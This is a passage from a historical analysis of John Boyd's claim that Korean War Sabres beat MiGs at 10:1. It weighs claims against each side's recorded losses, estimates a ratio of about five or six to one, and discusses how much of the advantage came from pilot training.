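It is not certain which work Boyd meant, but Robinson suggests two reports from the university's Institute for Air Weapons Research. One, from 1954, was about the Sabre's gunsight. The other, by Dennis Strawbridge and Nannette Kahn in 1955, accepted the 10:1 ratio but stressed that the Air Force had credited Sabre pilots who never opened fire with many MiGs whose pilots had lost control and then crashed or bailed out. Boyd might have welcomed that finding, because a pilot who loses control before anyone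 shoots at him looks like a good example of disorientation, unless the fault was in the aircraft. As Robinson describes them, neither report would have given Boyd a much lower ratio.

The flight tests that Boyd named were part of the Lightweight Fighter program, which he had helped to promote from inside the Pentagon. General Dynamics built the single-engine YF-16, and Northrop built the twin-engine YF-17. In 1974 pilots flew both types in a fly-off, a flight-test competition between prototypes. The Air Force announced in January 1975 that the YF-16 had won, and it became the F-16.

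Richards counts the fly-off among the "strange phenomena" that Boyd wanted to explain, which implies that the energy charts had not predicted its outcome. Boyd's followers usually say that the charts showed the two prototypes to be close, yet the pilots clearly preferred the YF-16 because it could change so abruptly from one maneuver to another. In the October cover article of Air Force Magazine (1976), the program's test director explained why the YF-16 was one of the most exciting aircraft he had ever flown. But such enthusiasm does not show which quality of the aircraft the pilots were responding to.

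A fly-off has some advantages over a war as evidence about aircraft. The same pilot can fly both planes, which largely cancels out differences in skill. He can also repeat a maneuver under the same conditions, and nobody has to guess whether an enemy plane went down. If one prototype did better than its energy chart predicted, something other than energy must have made the difference, and quick transitions are a plausible explanation.

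The prototype tests are much weaker evidence about war, because the pilots knew that nobody would kill them and had no reason to panic. The same is true of the NASA simulations and the mock fights Boyd compared them with. Of the three puzzles behind the 1976 briefing, Korea was the only one in which men on the losing side could have become disoriented and died as a result. Boyd could have learned from the prototypes that agility matters in ways his charts had left out, but not that a faster tempo makes the enemy break down mentally.

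The dates favor Boyd's own account of where the idea came from. The fly-off took place two years before the briefing on fast transients, whereas Boyd had left Korea more than twenty years before it. If the Korean puzzle had been enough to suggest the loop, it is odd that he spent so long working on energy first.

Boyd's reply calls for caution, though, because he wrote it after Spiller had questioned the Korean data, when it suited him to give the theory another source. He had also used Korea as his leading example in 1978, and by Richards's account it was already one of the three puzzles in 1976. Boyd probably got the idea of fast transients from working on the prototypes and then recognized the same pattern in the Sabre. This would also explain why he picked out the Sabre's canopy and hydraulics. The YF-16, which he had just watched win, had a large bubble canopy and controls that sent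 the pilot's commands to the tail and wings as electrical signals, and he may have looked for similar features in the Sabre. This is conjecture, and a dated note by Boyd from 1974 or 1975 would be better evidence than later recollections.

Whichever account is right, it does not answer Spiller's question, which was whether the data were sound. Boyd replied mainly about where the idea had come from. By then, he had been citing an 11:1 ratio to audiences as evidence for the loop, so he still needed to defend that ratio even if he had first thought of the loop while watching a YF-16.

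### How the example spread

Most people met the argument in other people's books and articles. The journalist James Fallows brought it to a wide public in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1979. William Lind, a civilian campaigner for military reform, used it in a handbook for Marines, and the strategist Colin Gray used it in a general work on strategy. Hammond, Coram and Frans Osinga each wrote a book about Boyd and repeated it there, as did Spinney in a tribute and Richards in a book for business readers. Robinson collected their statements about the Korean result:

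| Writer | Work | Korean result | Connection with Boyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallows | "The Muscle-Bound Super Power" (1979) | Sabres "consistently gunned down" MiGs | Boyd was largely the source for his articles |
| Lind | *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* (1985) | 10:1 | Follower |
| Spinney | "Genghis John" (1997) | 10:1 | Close associate |
| Gray | *Modern Strategy* (1999) | 10:1 | Academic strategist |
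| Hammond | *The Mind of War* (2001) | 10:1, varying between 4.9:1 and 20:1 | Worked with Boyd from 1991 |
| Coram | *Boyd* (2002) | 10:1, with doubts | Biographer |
| Richards | *Certain to Win* (2004) | 10:1 | Close associate |
| Osinga | *Science, Strategy and War* (2006) | 10:1 | Academic study of his ideas |

The agreement among these eight writers is very weak evidence for the ratio, because the figure goes back to the Air Force's own count of its victories and several of the writers had learned the argument from Boyd himself. Hammond's introduction to the *Discourse* describes Boyd as largely the source of Fallows's articles. Coram questioned the figure but kept it because it was still in the published histories.

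Gray's book moves from Korea to a general theory in a few lines. He introduces Boyd as someone who had investigated why Sabres did so well against MiGs, gives the ratio in brackets, and credits him with finding in the loop "the essential logic of success in battle". He then calls the loop a grand theory and Boyd "an outstanding general theorist of strategy". Hammond's introduction quotes this praise but omits the lines about Korea, which were Gray's evidence for the loop. Hammond gives the 10:1 ratio later, to show how much worse American pilots did in Vietnam.

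The comparison with Vietnam gave people another reason to repeat the figure. Reformers could use it to argue that the Air Force had declined since Korea, and the Air Force could take pride in it, so neither Boyd's admirers nor his opponents in the service had much to gain from checking it. Robinson credits the belief in a decline with encouraging the Air Force and the Navy to create the Red Flag exercises and the Top Gun program, which made their pilots better.

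Walter Kross, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, challenged it in print in 1985, while Boyd was still giving his briefings. Kross reported the view of the service's tactical planners that the ratio had been only 4.9:1 while Russians were flying the MiGs and 20:1 in the last six months, after they had left. Hammond later printed the same figures. They count against Boyd's third premise, because they suggest that the ratio quadrupled when the enemy's pilots changed. Kross's date for the Russian departure, January 1953, is certainly too early, and his figures rest on American claims. Even so, a reader who took them seriously should have hesitated to dismiss pilot skill.

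Boyd's own service added to the appeal of the example. Many press outlets have called him an ace, meaning a pilot with at least five victories. Hankins (2018) writes that he was not one and that he never fired his guns in combat. If so, the damaged MiG in AVweb's account needs another explanation. Listeners who believed Boyd was an ace would naturally have assumed that he was describing how he had won his own fights.

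It is harder to tell how many people the Korean example convinced. Robinson's case that it was decisive depends mostly on how prominently it appears in these books, and a writer may open with a vivid story that had little to do with why he believes the theory. Van Riper's foreword suggests other reasons, at least for the Marines. He came back from Vietnam dissatisfied with what his instructors had taught him about war, looked for something better in military history, and found that the new ideas held up in war games and field exercises. In 1977 or 1978 his twin brother sent him an early Boyd briefing, with a note on the cover saying that its author was either the most brilliant officer he had ever listened to "or he is nuts". Van Riper does not describe Korea as decisive.

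Robinson was highly critical of Boyd in his 2021 book, *The Blind Strategist*, but still accepted both the 10:1 ratio and the loop as its explanation. He withdrew this view only after Hankins wrote to him in July 2023 that the ratio was "almost certainly wrong".

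## How many aircraft did each side lose to the other?

The 10:1 ratio comes from US Air Force figures. The Air Force credited its Sabre pilots with shooting down 792 MiG-15s and counted 78 Sabres lost in air combat, or 10.2 victories for every loss. Some official tallies list 800 MiGs and 79 Sabres, which gives nearly the same ratio.

The 792 MiGs are the number claimed shot down, while the 78 Sabres are actual losses, counting only those the Air Force attributed to enemy aircraft. Errors in either count would tend to make the Sabre's record look better than it was. A damaged MiG that got back to base could still be claimed as a kill, and a Sabre that disappeared into cloud after a fight might be left out of the 78.

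An error in the number of Sabres lost to MiGs changes the ratio more than an equal error in the number of MiGs claimed, because the losses were far fewer. *Silver Wings, Golden Valor* (Hallion, 2006) reports that the US Air Force lost 1,466 aircraft of all types. If just 40 of those were Sabres that MiGs shot down but the Air Force attributed to other causes, the true number lost to MiGs would be 118 rather than 78, and the ratio would fall to 6.7:1. Forty false victories among the claims would lower it only to 9.6:1.

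### How a pilot got credit for a MiG

Each Sabre carried a gun camera that filmed the view ahead while the pilot fired. His unit judged his claims from this film and from what his wingman and other pilots had seen. The film could show bullets striking a MiG, but it usually ended long before the MiG reached the ground. An aircraft damaged at 30,000 feet had almost six miles of altitude in which to recover.

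Honest pilots therefore claimed more aircraft than they had shot down. *Trends in Air to Air Combat*, a study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American research institute, gives another reason: in a crowded fight, two pilots may shoot at the same aircraft and both sincerely claim it.

Historians can measure overclaiming by dividing one side's claims by the losses in the other side's records. In May 1940, for example, British fighter pilots claimed 499 German aircraft over France, but German documents show 299 lost to the British and French combined. The British therefore overclaimed by a factor of at least 1.7. American studies during the Second World War, which CSBA also cites, put the factor at about three for fighter crews and ten for bomber crews.

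The Sabre's light bullets made the film harder to interpret. *North Korean MiG-15 at the Chinese Aviation Museum*, on the website Weapons and Warfare, cites one source for a rule that thirteen visible hits counted as a victory, and calls the rule optimistic. The Soviet ace Sergei Kramarenko recalled MiGs that came home with "forty or fifty holes". By one Air Force estimate, only 6 to 10% of the bullets in an attack from behind could destroy a MiG. If that chance applied separately to each hit, thirteen hits would include at least one such bullet in 55 to 75% of cases. A unit that credited a MiG after exactly thirteen hits would overclaim by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, or by more if some of those bullets failed to destroy the aircraft. It is unclear how many units used the rule.

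Some MiGs went down without a shot being fired at them. *Air Superiority in Korea*, a lecture by Werrell, one of the main American historians of the Sabre, reports that American pilots saw 56 MiGs fall into spins in 1952 and 1953. In 35 of those cases they also saw the MiG crash or its pilot bail out. The other 21 may have recovered. A Sabre pilot who looked away after seeing a MiG spin had good reason to think he had won, but he could have been wrong more than a third of the time.

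Standards for confirming kills may also have slipped as the war went on. Robinson quotes Thomas McKelvey Cleaver, who wrote a 2019 history of the air war. Cleaver writes that by 1952 the Air Force accepted film of a MiG as proof of a kill even if nobody had seen the plane crash, explode or lose its pilot. He compares the MiG total with the body count in Vietnam because commanders used both numbers to measure their own success.

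The film for other claims no longer exists. American pilots often crossed the Yalu against orders, and some officers destroyed footage of fights over China and gave false locations for the victories. This makes it harder to match those claims with Soviet or Chinese losses. Many of these claims were probably sound, though, because MiGs shot down close to their airfields crashed where the Sabre pilots could see them.

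### How the Air Force counted its lost Sabres

The Air Force produced several totals for lost Sabres, and the highest is almost four times the lowest.

| Sabres lost | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 58 | Air combat, as the Air Force first reported it |
| 78 or 79 | Air combat, after revision |
| 110 | Enemy action, in the official figure that Robinson cites |
| 175 | Enemy action, in the Air Force's statistical digests, including ground fire and aircraft that got home but were beyond repair |
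| 224 | All causes, including accidents (other counts run from 218 to 246) |

The count of 110 lost Sabres is 32 higher than the count of 78. The additional Sabres were presumably shot down by ground fire or failed to return for unknown reasons. Air Force lists include between 26 and 38 unexplained losses, and MiGs probably caused many of them.

The Air Force attributed the loss of 114 Sabres to other causes. The Russian historian Igor Seidov, whom Robinson quotes, asks whether that is too many to believe. MiGs may well have damaged some of them, but the number is not absurd for an early jet. By the start of August 1953, the Air Force had recorded 643 major Sabre accidents and blamed 290 of them on faulty parts or maintenance.

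Cleaver says that an aircraft that got back to base did not count as a combat loss, even if it never flew again. The statistical digests seem to contradict him, because their total of 175 includes Sabres that the Air Force wrote off as "beyond economic repair" after they returned. He could still be right about the smaller totals. If they leave out these Sabres, that would explain much of the gap between 110 and 175. In that case the Air Force recorded the losses but left them out of the figure it used for its ratio.

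Casualty records offer a partial check. They list 120 Sabre pilots: 54 who died, 26 who returned from captivity and 40 who were rescued. Ground fire and operational causes account for 22 of them, leaving 98, close to the roughly 100 Sabres that Werrell thinks the Air Force lost in air combat. This count still depends on judgments about why each pilot went down, but a squadron could misclassify a damaged aircraft much more easily than it could lose track of a pilot.

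Counting pilots misses any Sabre that landed safely but was then scrapped. Subtracting the 22 pilots lost to other causes from the 175 losses in the digests gives a rough upper limit of 153 Sabres lost to MiGs, including those scrapped. This is probably too high, since ground fire must have ruined some of the aircraft that got home. So MiGs brought down about 100 Sabres and may have put as many as 150 in total permanently out of action.

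Werrell went through the Air Force's records and found no evidence of a conspiracy to conceal losses. Hiding them would have been hard, because a fighter wing that lost a Sabre had to account for it and needed a replacement. Misreporting the cause of a loss would have been easier, so the total of 224 losses is more trustworthy than any of the figures for air combat.

### What the other side lost and claimed

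Historians can use Soviet and Chinese figures for their own losses instead of American claims. Weapons and Warfare cites post-Soviet sources that list 319 MiGs shot down in combat, 309 of them by Sabres. Other Soviet totals range from 335 to 345 aircraft. These larger totals may include accidents, but they are not broken down by cause.

The Chinese air force acknowledges losing 224 MiGs, all of them to Sabres, although some accounts give figures as high as 271. Werrell puts the combined Soviet and Chinese losses at about 540, close to the total of 543 from adding 319 Soviet losses to the 224 Chinese ones.

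The North Korean figure is little better than a guess. Weapons and Warfare says that no North Korean records exist and that a defector thought his side had lost at least 100 MiGs. The 309 Soviet and 224 Chinese losses add up to 533 MiGs shot down by Sabres, or 633 if the defector's minimum of 100 is included.

Werrell considers the Soviet and Chinese figures discredited because together they claimed to have shot down about 860 Sabres, far more than the Americans lost. He therefore uses the American claims as his count of MiGs shot down and doubts that anyone will ever resolve the dispute.

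That seems too pessimistic. An air force can exaggerate its victories and still keep a fair record of its own losses. Werrell himself seems to think the Americans did, since he trusts their count of lost Sabres. According to Robinson, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson argue in their 2012 comparison of the two fighters that politics and propaganda influence the award of victories, while supply officers have to document missing equipment more carefully.

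Soviet pilot losses are consistent with the aircraft losses. Published figures range from 120 to more than 200 pilots killed, with about 340 aircraft lost. The Americans lost roughly two Sabres for each pilot killed, and at the same rate the Soviets would have lost about 170 pilots. Soviet commanders could still have concealed some combat losses by calling them accidents, as American commanders could, so the true number of MiGs shot down may be somewhat higher than 533, even before counting North Korean losses.

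The Chinese historian Xiaoming Zhang, whom Robinson also quotes, complains that American histories tend to ignore or dismiss Chinese sources. His complaint is fair where losses are concerned, but Chinese, North Korean and Soviet claims of aircraft shot down are far too high. Soviet tallies run from 594 to 650 Sabres, and Chinese and North Korean tallies add another 211 to 330. The total of 805 to 980 is roughly four times the number of Sabres that the US Air Force lost to all causes, including accidents. MiGs probably destroyed 100 to 150 Sabres, so the claims are between five and ten times the likely number.

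By the same test, the Sabre pilots did much better. Their 792 claims are 1.5 times the Soviet and Chinese losses to Sabres, or 1.25 times the total if the defector's guess is included. This is surprisingly accurate by the standards of the Second World War, and hard to reconcile with Cleaver's comparison to the body count. The Soviet and Chinese records might attribute to Sabres some MiGs that crashed for other reasons, which would make the American claims look more accurate than they were. But the 10:1 ratio can be too high even if the Americans did not invent most of their victories.

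### A worked example: December 1950 to July 1951

CSBA compares both sides' claims with both sides' losses for the first eight months of fighting between the two jets. Nearly all the MiG pilots in that period were Soviet, since Chinese and North Korean pilots joined in large numbers only toward the end of 1951. The missing North Korean records are therefore not a problem for this comparison.

| December 1950 to July 1951 | Claims | Enemy's actual losses | Overclaiming factor |
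|---|---|---|---|
| American Sabre pilots | 45 | 19 MiGs | 2.37 |
| Soviet MiG pilots | 37 | 14 Sabres | 2.64 |

The Americans claimed 45 MiGs when 19 were lost, overclaiming by a factor of about 2.4. The Soviets claimed 37 Sabres when 14 were lost, a factor of about 2.6. Based on the actual losses, the exchange ratio was about 1.4 MiGs for every Sabre.

As with the totals for the whole war, each side's own figures would have shown it winning. The Americans claimed 45 kills and lost 14 aircraft, which would have given them a ratio of 3.2:1. The Soviets claimed 37 and lost 19, which would have given them 1.9:1.

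The early Soviet claims were particularly inaccurate. Soviet pilots claimed between 11 and 14 Sabres in December 1950, when the Americans lost one in air combat. If those claims are among the same 37 claims, the Soviets claimed only 23 to 26 Sabres from January to July, when the Americans lost 13. That would lower their overclaiming factor to about two. The pilots may have learned to judge their hits better, or they may have made unusually bad reports in the excitement of their first weeks against a new enemy.

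The ratio of 1.4 is also less informative than it looks because it is based on only 33 aircraft. If each loss had been equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 14 would have occurred by chance about half the time. Reclassifying two Sabres from an unknown cause to air combat would lower the ratio to 1.2. The losses fit Dick Becker's memory of the first year as a draw, but they are too few to establish whether either side was slightly ahead. CSBA says its count of MiG losses comes from official Russian figures released after the Soviet collapse, but it does not identify the documents, so the count is hard to check.

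American claims must have become more accurate after the first eight months, when the overclaiming factor was 2.37. Applying that factor to all 792 claims would give 334 MiGs, far fewer than the 533 that the Soviets and Chinese say they lost to Sabres. Excluding the first eight months leaves 747 claims against 514 to 614 recorded or estimated losses, an overclaiming factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

This seems to conflict with Cleaver's claim that the Air Force had lowered its standards of proof by 1952, since looser standards should have led to more overclaiming, all else being equal. One possible explanation is that less experienced opponents were more likely to bail out or crash in view of the attacking pilot. Another is that some of the later MiGs went down near their own airfields. In either case, the relaxed rules could have admitted weak claims without making the total much less accurate.

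### The later estimates

Historians and analysts have since put the ratio for the whole war anywhere from about 8:1 to nearly even. The official American position has also softened, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force now gives "about 8:1", close to Werrell's estimate. The table shows what each estimate appears to be based on.

| Estimate | MiGs per Sabre | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Official wartime figure | 10.2 | 792 claims divided by 78 Sabres |
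| Werrell | 8.2 | About 800 claims divided by about 100 Sabres |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 | 566 Soviet and Chinese losses divided by 92 or 97 Sabres |
| Hankins | 5 or 6 | A curator's judgment, with no calculation |
| RAND briefing | 1.8 or about 2 | Unnamed "recent scholarship" |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 | Unnamed researchers |
| Napier | None | He rejects the comparison |

Werrell's ratio of 8.2 appears in his 2005 book on the Sabre, which Robinson cites. In his lecture, Werrell rounds the calculation to 800 claims divided by about 100 Sabres lost, or 8:1. Dividing by 98, the number from the casualty records, would give 8.2. Werrell therefore corrects the official count of Sabres lost but barely changes the American claims.

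Dildy and Thompson also replace American claims with Soviet and Chinese losses, and their book gives a ratio of 5.835. A review in Cybermodeler Online reports that they counted 566 MiGs and 92 Sabres lost. Those numbers give 6.15, so at least one is wrong or Dildy and Thompson used another figure in their final calculation. Dividing 566 by 97 gives 5.835, which suggests that they counted 97 Sabres. If so, they and Werrell have almost the same figure for American losses, and nearly all of the difference between 8.2 and 5.8 comes from how they count MiGs.

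The same review says that the North Koreans did not list their losses, so the 566 leaves them out. Adding the defector's 100 would raise Dildy and Thompson's ratio to 6.9. But the Soviet and Chinese figures attribute only 533 MiGs to Sabres, so the 566 may include aircraft lost in other ways. Using 533 would lower the ratio to 5.5. Michael Hankins, the Smithsonian curator whose message led Robinson to abandon the 10:1 figure, calls five or six to one reasonable in Air & Space magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age*.

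The figure from RAND, an American research organization that works largely for the military, is harder to trace. *Air Combat Past, Present and Future* (Stillion and Perdue, 2008) is mainly about a possible war over Taiwan, and it uses Korea to argue that better aircraft and pilots can make up for only so much numerical inferiority. A speaker's note on one slide reads "Korea overall kill ratio probably ~ 2:1" and gives no source.

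The more precise 1.8:1 circulates in popular accounts of the Sabre. According to one of them, a photograph caption posted online by Hanko, RAND took the figure from unnamed "recent scholarship", and the ratio against Soviet pilots was lower. John Stillion later wrote the CSBA study *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (2015), which includes a count of aircraft with his figure for the early fighting. The RAND estimate has no such count, so RAND's reputation should add very little to its credibility.

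Hanko's caption also attributes a ratio closer to 2:1 to Robert Dorr, Jon Lake and Warren Thompson. Thompson, who has worked on the subject for years, later arrived at 5.8:1 with Dildy. If the caption reports the earlier book correctly, his two estimates differ by almost a factor of three.

Cleaver's estimate has a similar weakness. Robinson found that Cleaver's book gives the ratio as between 1.3 and 1.5 in one place and between 1.1 and 1.3 in another, attributing it both times to unnamed "researchers". Cleaver's criticisms of the crediting rules and the loss categories may all be correct, but they show only that 10:1 is too high and don't establish 1.3 as the true ratio.

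In his 2021 history, Michael Napier agrees that the 10:1 ratio does not hold up to scrutiny but declines to offer another. He argues that comparing only Sabres with MiGs distorts the air war, because the MiGs also fought many other types of aircraft. That is a good reason not to judge the whole air war by the ratio. But Boyd used it to explain fights between Sabres and MiGs, so testing his argument requires an estimate of the ratio in those fights.

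### Which figures to believe

The next table applies each plausible count of MiGs to each count of Sabres.

| MiGs lost to Sabres | 78 Sabres | 98 Sabres | 150 Sabres | 224 Sabres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 792 (American claims) | 10.2 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 633 (recorded losses plus 100 North Korean) | 8.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 533 (recorded Soviet and Chinese losses) | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The ratio is more sensitive to the Sabre count than to the MiG count. Cutting MiG losses from 792 to 533 lowers it by a third, while raising Sabre losses from 78 to 150 lowers it by almost half. The last column deliberately overstates the MiGs' victories by counting every Sabre lost in Korea as shot down by a MiG, including those that flew into hills or collapsed on landing, and even then the ratio does not fall below 2.4.

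The lowest published estimates fail this test. If Sabres shot down 533 MiGs and the ratio was 1.8:1, MiGs must have destroyed 296 Sabres. Cleaver's highest ratio, 1.5:1, implies 355 Sabres destroyed, and his lowest implies 485. But the highest count of Sabres lost for any reason is 246. These ratios could be right only if at least 50 lost Sabres are missing from every American total, or if the Soviets and Chinese exaggerated their own losses to the Sabre, and neither seems likely.

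An honest mistake could produce such a low number. Dividing the 309 Soviet MiGs lost to Sabres by the 224 Sabres lost to all causes gives 1.4, but this leaves out Chinese and North Korean losses and counts Sabres lost in accidents as losses to MiGs. The ratio for the early fighting, when the opponents were mostly Soviet, is also 1.4. Estimates of this size may have started as ratios against Soviet pilots, or for the first months, and lost that qualification as writers copied one another. This is a guess, and the unnamed researchers may have had a better basis for their figure.

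For now, recorded losses are better evidence than the claimed victories behind the higher estimates. Werrell's figure of 8.2 can be right only if almost every American claim is true, yet his lecture explains why pilots in a fast fight could not be sure what had happened to their targets. It would also mean that the North Koreans lost about 270 MiGs, or that the Soviets and Chinese left a great many losses out of their records. Someone may still find evidence of that.

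For aircraft actually shot down, the best-supported range is therefore about 5.4 to 6.5 MiGs per Sabre. Counting Sabres that returned but never flew again could lower the ratio to about 4. But a fair comparison would also have to count damaged MiGs that landed but never flew again, and no usable count of them exists. Dildy and Thompson's 5.8 is the most defensible published estimate, despite the confusion over its divisor.

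Robinson concludes that the Sabre pilots did only slightly better overall, which goes further than this evidence allows. He cites Cleaver's near-even ratio, but he also cites Dildy and Thompson's 5.8:1, which is a large advantage. Given what Boyd's energy charts showed, a ratio of five or six to one would have puzzled him too, though much less than the 11:1 he quoted to his audiences.

A ratio of 5.8:1 still weakens Boyd's argument considerably. If we again assume that better pilots alone accounted for a 3:1 ratio, Boyd has a factor of only 1.9 left to explain, compared with 3.4 at the official ratio. We would also have to account for MiGs shot down while landing, and for any advantage the Sabre pilots had in equipment, before counting any of the remainder as evidence for a faster loop.

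## How much of the Sabre's advantage came from its pilots?

Most of the Sabre's advantage probably came from its pilots. Sabres only slightly outscored the best Soviet units, but they shot down about nine MiGs for each loss against other MiG units, which flew the same fighter as the Soviets. Boyd thought better training was too small a factor to explain the Sabre's kill ratio, but Werrell attributes American air superiority to pilots who were more experienced, better trained and more aggressive than their opponents.

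### The same MiG with different pilots

Dildy and Thompson's overall kill ratio of 5.8:1 for the Sabre combines two very different results. Robinson reports that they found a ratio of 1.4:1 against the elite Soviet divisions, the 303rd and 324th, and 9.07:1 against all other Soviet, Chinese and North Korean units.

The overall ratio is an average of these two, weighted by the share of Sabre losses that each group caused. If the elite divisions caused a share x:

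1.4x + 9.07(1 − x) = 5.835

This gives x = 0.42. If Dildy and Thompson counted 97 Sabres, as their arithmetic suggests, the two elite divisions shot down about 41 of them and lost about 57 MiGs. The other units shot down about 56 and lost about 508. The elite divisions therefore caused 42% of the Sabre losses and took a tenth of the MiG losses.

The overall ratio can therefore move a long way while both aircraft stay the same:

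| Share of Sabre losses caused by the elite divisions | Overall exchange ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1 |
| 25% | 7.2 |
| 42% | 5.8 |
| 75% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1.4 |

The contrast holds among Soviet pilots alone. Soviet records list 309 MiGs lost to Sabres. Subtracting the elite divisions' 57 leaves 252, and the other Soviet units can have shot down at most 56 Sabres, so the ratio against them was at least 4.5:1. (This also rules out the figure of about 1.3:1 against Soviet pilots generally, which Hanko attributes to RAND. At that ratio, the Soviets would have shot down 238 Sabres.)

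The Sabre had its bubble canopy and hydraulic controls no matter who flew the MiG. If those features had been enough to produce a lopsided result, they should have done so against the elite divisions too. Dividing 5.8 by 1.4 gives 4.1, a rough estimate of how much weaker opponents raised the overall ratio. The earlier illustration assumed a factor of 3 for pilot skill, which left 1.9 for everything else. Using 4.1 instead leaves only 1.4.

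That estimate is probably too high. The elite divisions had left by the spring of 1952, and later MiG pilots faced more and better Sabres, as well as American patrols over their own airfields. The estimate also assumes that elite Soviet pilots and American pilots were equals, which nobody has shown. The 1.4 ratio is uncertain too. If each loss had been equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as 57 to 41 would occur about one time in eight.

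The wartime report of the Soviet Air Forces records how often their pilots entered combat by day and how many MiGs they lost, which allows a check that does not depend on American claims.

| Period | Times a pilot entered combat | MiGs lost | Entries per MiG lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1950 to end of 1951 | 7,986 | 71 | 112 |
| 1952 | 9,014 | 172 | 52 |
| January to July 1953 | 3,713 | 76 | 49 |

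In 1952, a Soviet pilot who entered a fight was about twice as likely to lose his aircraft as one earlier in the war. The timing fits the departure of the elite divisions, but the corps commander did not blame inexperience. He wrote that his corps was now fighting mainly enemy fighters, which were harder to hit than bombers, and that he had to bring Chinese units into battle at the same time.

The commander's first reason is a serious alternative explanation. Sabres made up 39% of the corps's daytime claims in the first period and 83% in 1952, so the later pilots met a more dangerous enemy more often. But he had little to gain from telling Moscow that it had sent him unprepared men.

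### Did the ratio jump when the Russians left?

The effect of pilot quality seems even larger in Kross's ratios, which were 4.9:1 up to December 1952 and 20:1 after the Russians had supposedly left.

These are almost certainly not Sabre ratios. Millikam and Frick (1970), in *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning*, reproduce an Air Force count of victories and losses by quarter, which covers every type of aircraft the service flew. Grouped by year, with an obvious misprint in the dates corrected, it looks like this:

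| Period | Enemy aircraft claimed | US Air Force aircraft lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1950 | 49 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 1951 | 175 | 56 | 3.1 |
| 1952 | 383 | 59 | 6.5 |
| January to July 1953 | 293 | 15 | 19.5 |

The first three rows add up to 607 claims and 124 losses, a ratio of 4.9:1, and the last row rounds to 20:1. Kross's two periods divide at the same date, so the planners he was quoting must have used this count or one very like it. The count's losses include bombers and slower fighters. The Air Force lost 31 aircraft in the last quarter of 1951 alone, around the time when MiGs forced the B-29s to stop flying by day, so that change accounts for some of the later improvement in the ratio.

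The rise was smaller for Sabres alone. According to Robinson, Werrell's book puts their ratio in 1953 at 13:1. Sabres must have made nearly all of the 293 claims that year, since other Air Force aircraft claimed only 36 MiGs in the whole war. At 13:1, about 22 Sabres were lost. Subtracting the 1953 claims and losses from Werrell's totals of 800 claims and about 98 losses leaves a ratio of about 6.7:1 before 1953. The Sabre's ratio roughly doubled, whereas Kross's figures suggest it quadrupled.

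Kross's explanation for the jump is wrong too, because the Russians were still flying. Even if every American claim in 1953 was correct, the 76 MiGs that the Soviet corps lost that year would be about a quarter of the total. The corps also reported that it bore most of the burden that year, because the Chinese and North Korean units could not operate in bad weather. Aviation Safety Network, relying on unofficial sources, credits the Soviet ace Semen Fedorets with shooting down Joseph McConnell, the top American ace of the war, on 12 April 1953, and dates Fedorets's last victory to 19 July.

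Taylor (1986), in *MIG Operations in Korea*, a study for the Air War College, says Sabre pilots believed that most skilled opponents, or "honchos", were Russian and most "recruits" were Chinese or North Korean. When good opponents became scarce, American pilots understandably concluded that the Russians had left. The Soviet figures suggest that many had stayed but were fighting less. Only 20% of their daytime sorties led to combat in 1953, compared with 38% the year before. A pilot who guesses an opponent's nationality from his skill also cannot use that guess to explain the skill.

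In March 1952 James Jabara, the first American jet ace, told a Royal Air Force audience that the Americans lost an average of one jet for every MiG they shot down. The Air Force's count for 1951 gives a ratio of kills to losses of 3.1:1, but its Sabre pilots were then overclaiming by a factor of about 2.4. Applying that factor to all the year's claims lowers the ratio to 1.3:1. This estimate is crude because the count covers every type of aircraft, but Jabara's remark looks much closer to the truth than the official figures of the time.

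Boyd, by contrast, saw the most one-sided months of the war. The Air Force counted 163 victories and five losses from April to June 1953. Aviation Week (1953) reported that in June alone the Air Force claimed 74 MiGs, with no Sabres shot down.

### Training and rotation

The American units mixed veterans with beginners. According to Taylor, each unit put new arrivals into a training flight under an experienced combat pilot. A Second World War veteran with a couple of thousand flying hours needed less preparation than a recent graduate with 350, and the unit commander decided when each man was ready. The first two or three missions were short and relatively safe. Since pilots went home individually, usually after about 100 missions, a squadron always had pilots who had already fought MiGs.

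American preparation had serious gaps. Benitez (2017) writes in *The Korean War and the Phoenix of Flight Leadership* that the gunnery school the Air Force opened in 1949 at its Las Vegas base, later named Nellis, taught pilots to fly and shoot but not to lead. He also writes that early Sabre formations flew in a wide "fighter wall", which gave more pilots a chance at a MiG but left them too far apart to help one another.

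According to Benitez, Frederick Blesse, a major with ten victories, corrected this in 1952 by bringing the wingman in closer behind his leader. The leader attacked while the wingman watched for other MiGs.

This improved teamwork without changing the aircraft, but its effect is hard to see in the numbers. The all-aircraft ratio stayed between 5.4 and 7.7 in every quarter of 1952 and rose sharply only after Blesse went home. His squadron finished the war with 142.5 victories, while another in the same wing had 218.5.

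The Soviets replaced entire divisions at once, so the 97th and 190th had no veterans to teach them when they replaced the 303rd and 324th in early 1952. Robinson thinks this greatly reduced the new divisions' effectiveness.

China rotated its units for a different reason. Its leaders wanted as many pilots as possible to gain combat experience, and they accepted the losses. The Chinese air force had been a small group of trainees in 1949, so most pilots who joined the fighting in late 1951 cannot have had much more than two years of flying experience. The Soviet corps introduced them to combat in stages. At first, Soviet pilots fought the Sabres and covered the Chinese as they withdrew. Later, the Chinese went in first with Soviet support, and finally they fought independently.

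In an account that Taylor reprints, Colonel Ben Preston, who commanded a Sabre group, described the MiG pilots' training cycle as he saw it from the air. New pilots first flew in ragged formations about 5,000 feet above the Sabres and watched. After some days their instructors began to dive on the Americans, then small groups of students joined in, and eventually the whole class came down to fight. The survivors left and another ragged formation appeared. Preston thought some of the instructors were as good as any pilots he had seen. A Sabre pilot's chances therefore depended partly on when in the cycle he met the MiGs and whether he fought a student or an instructor.

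### Who shot down the MiGs

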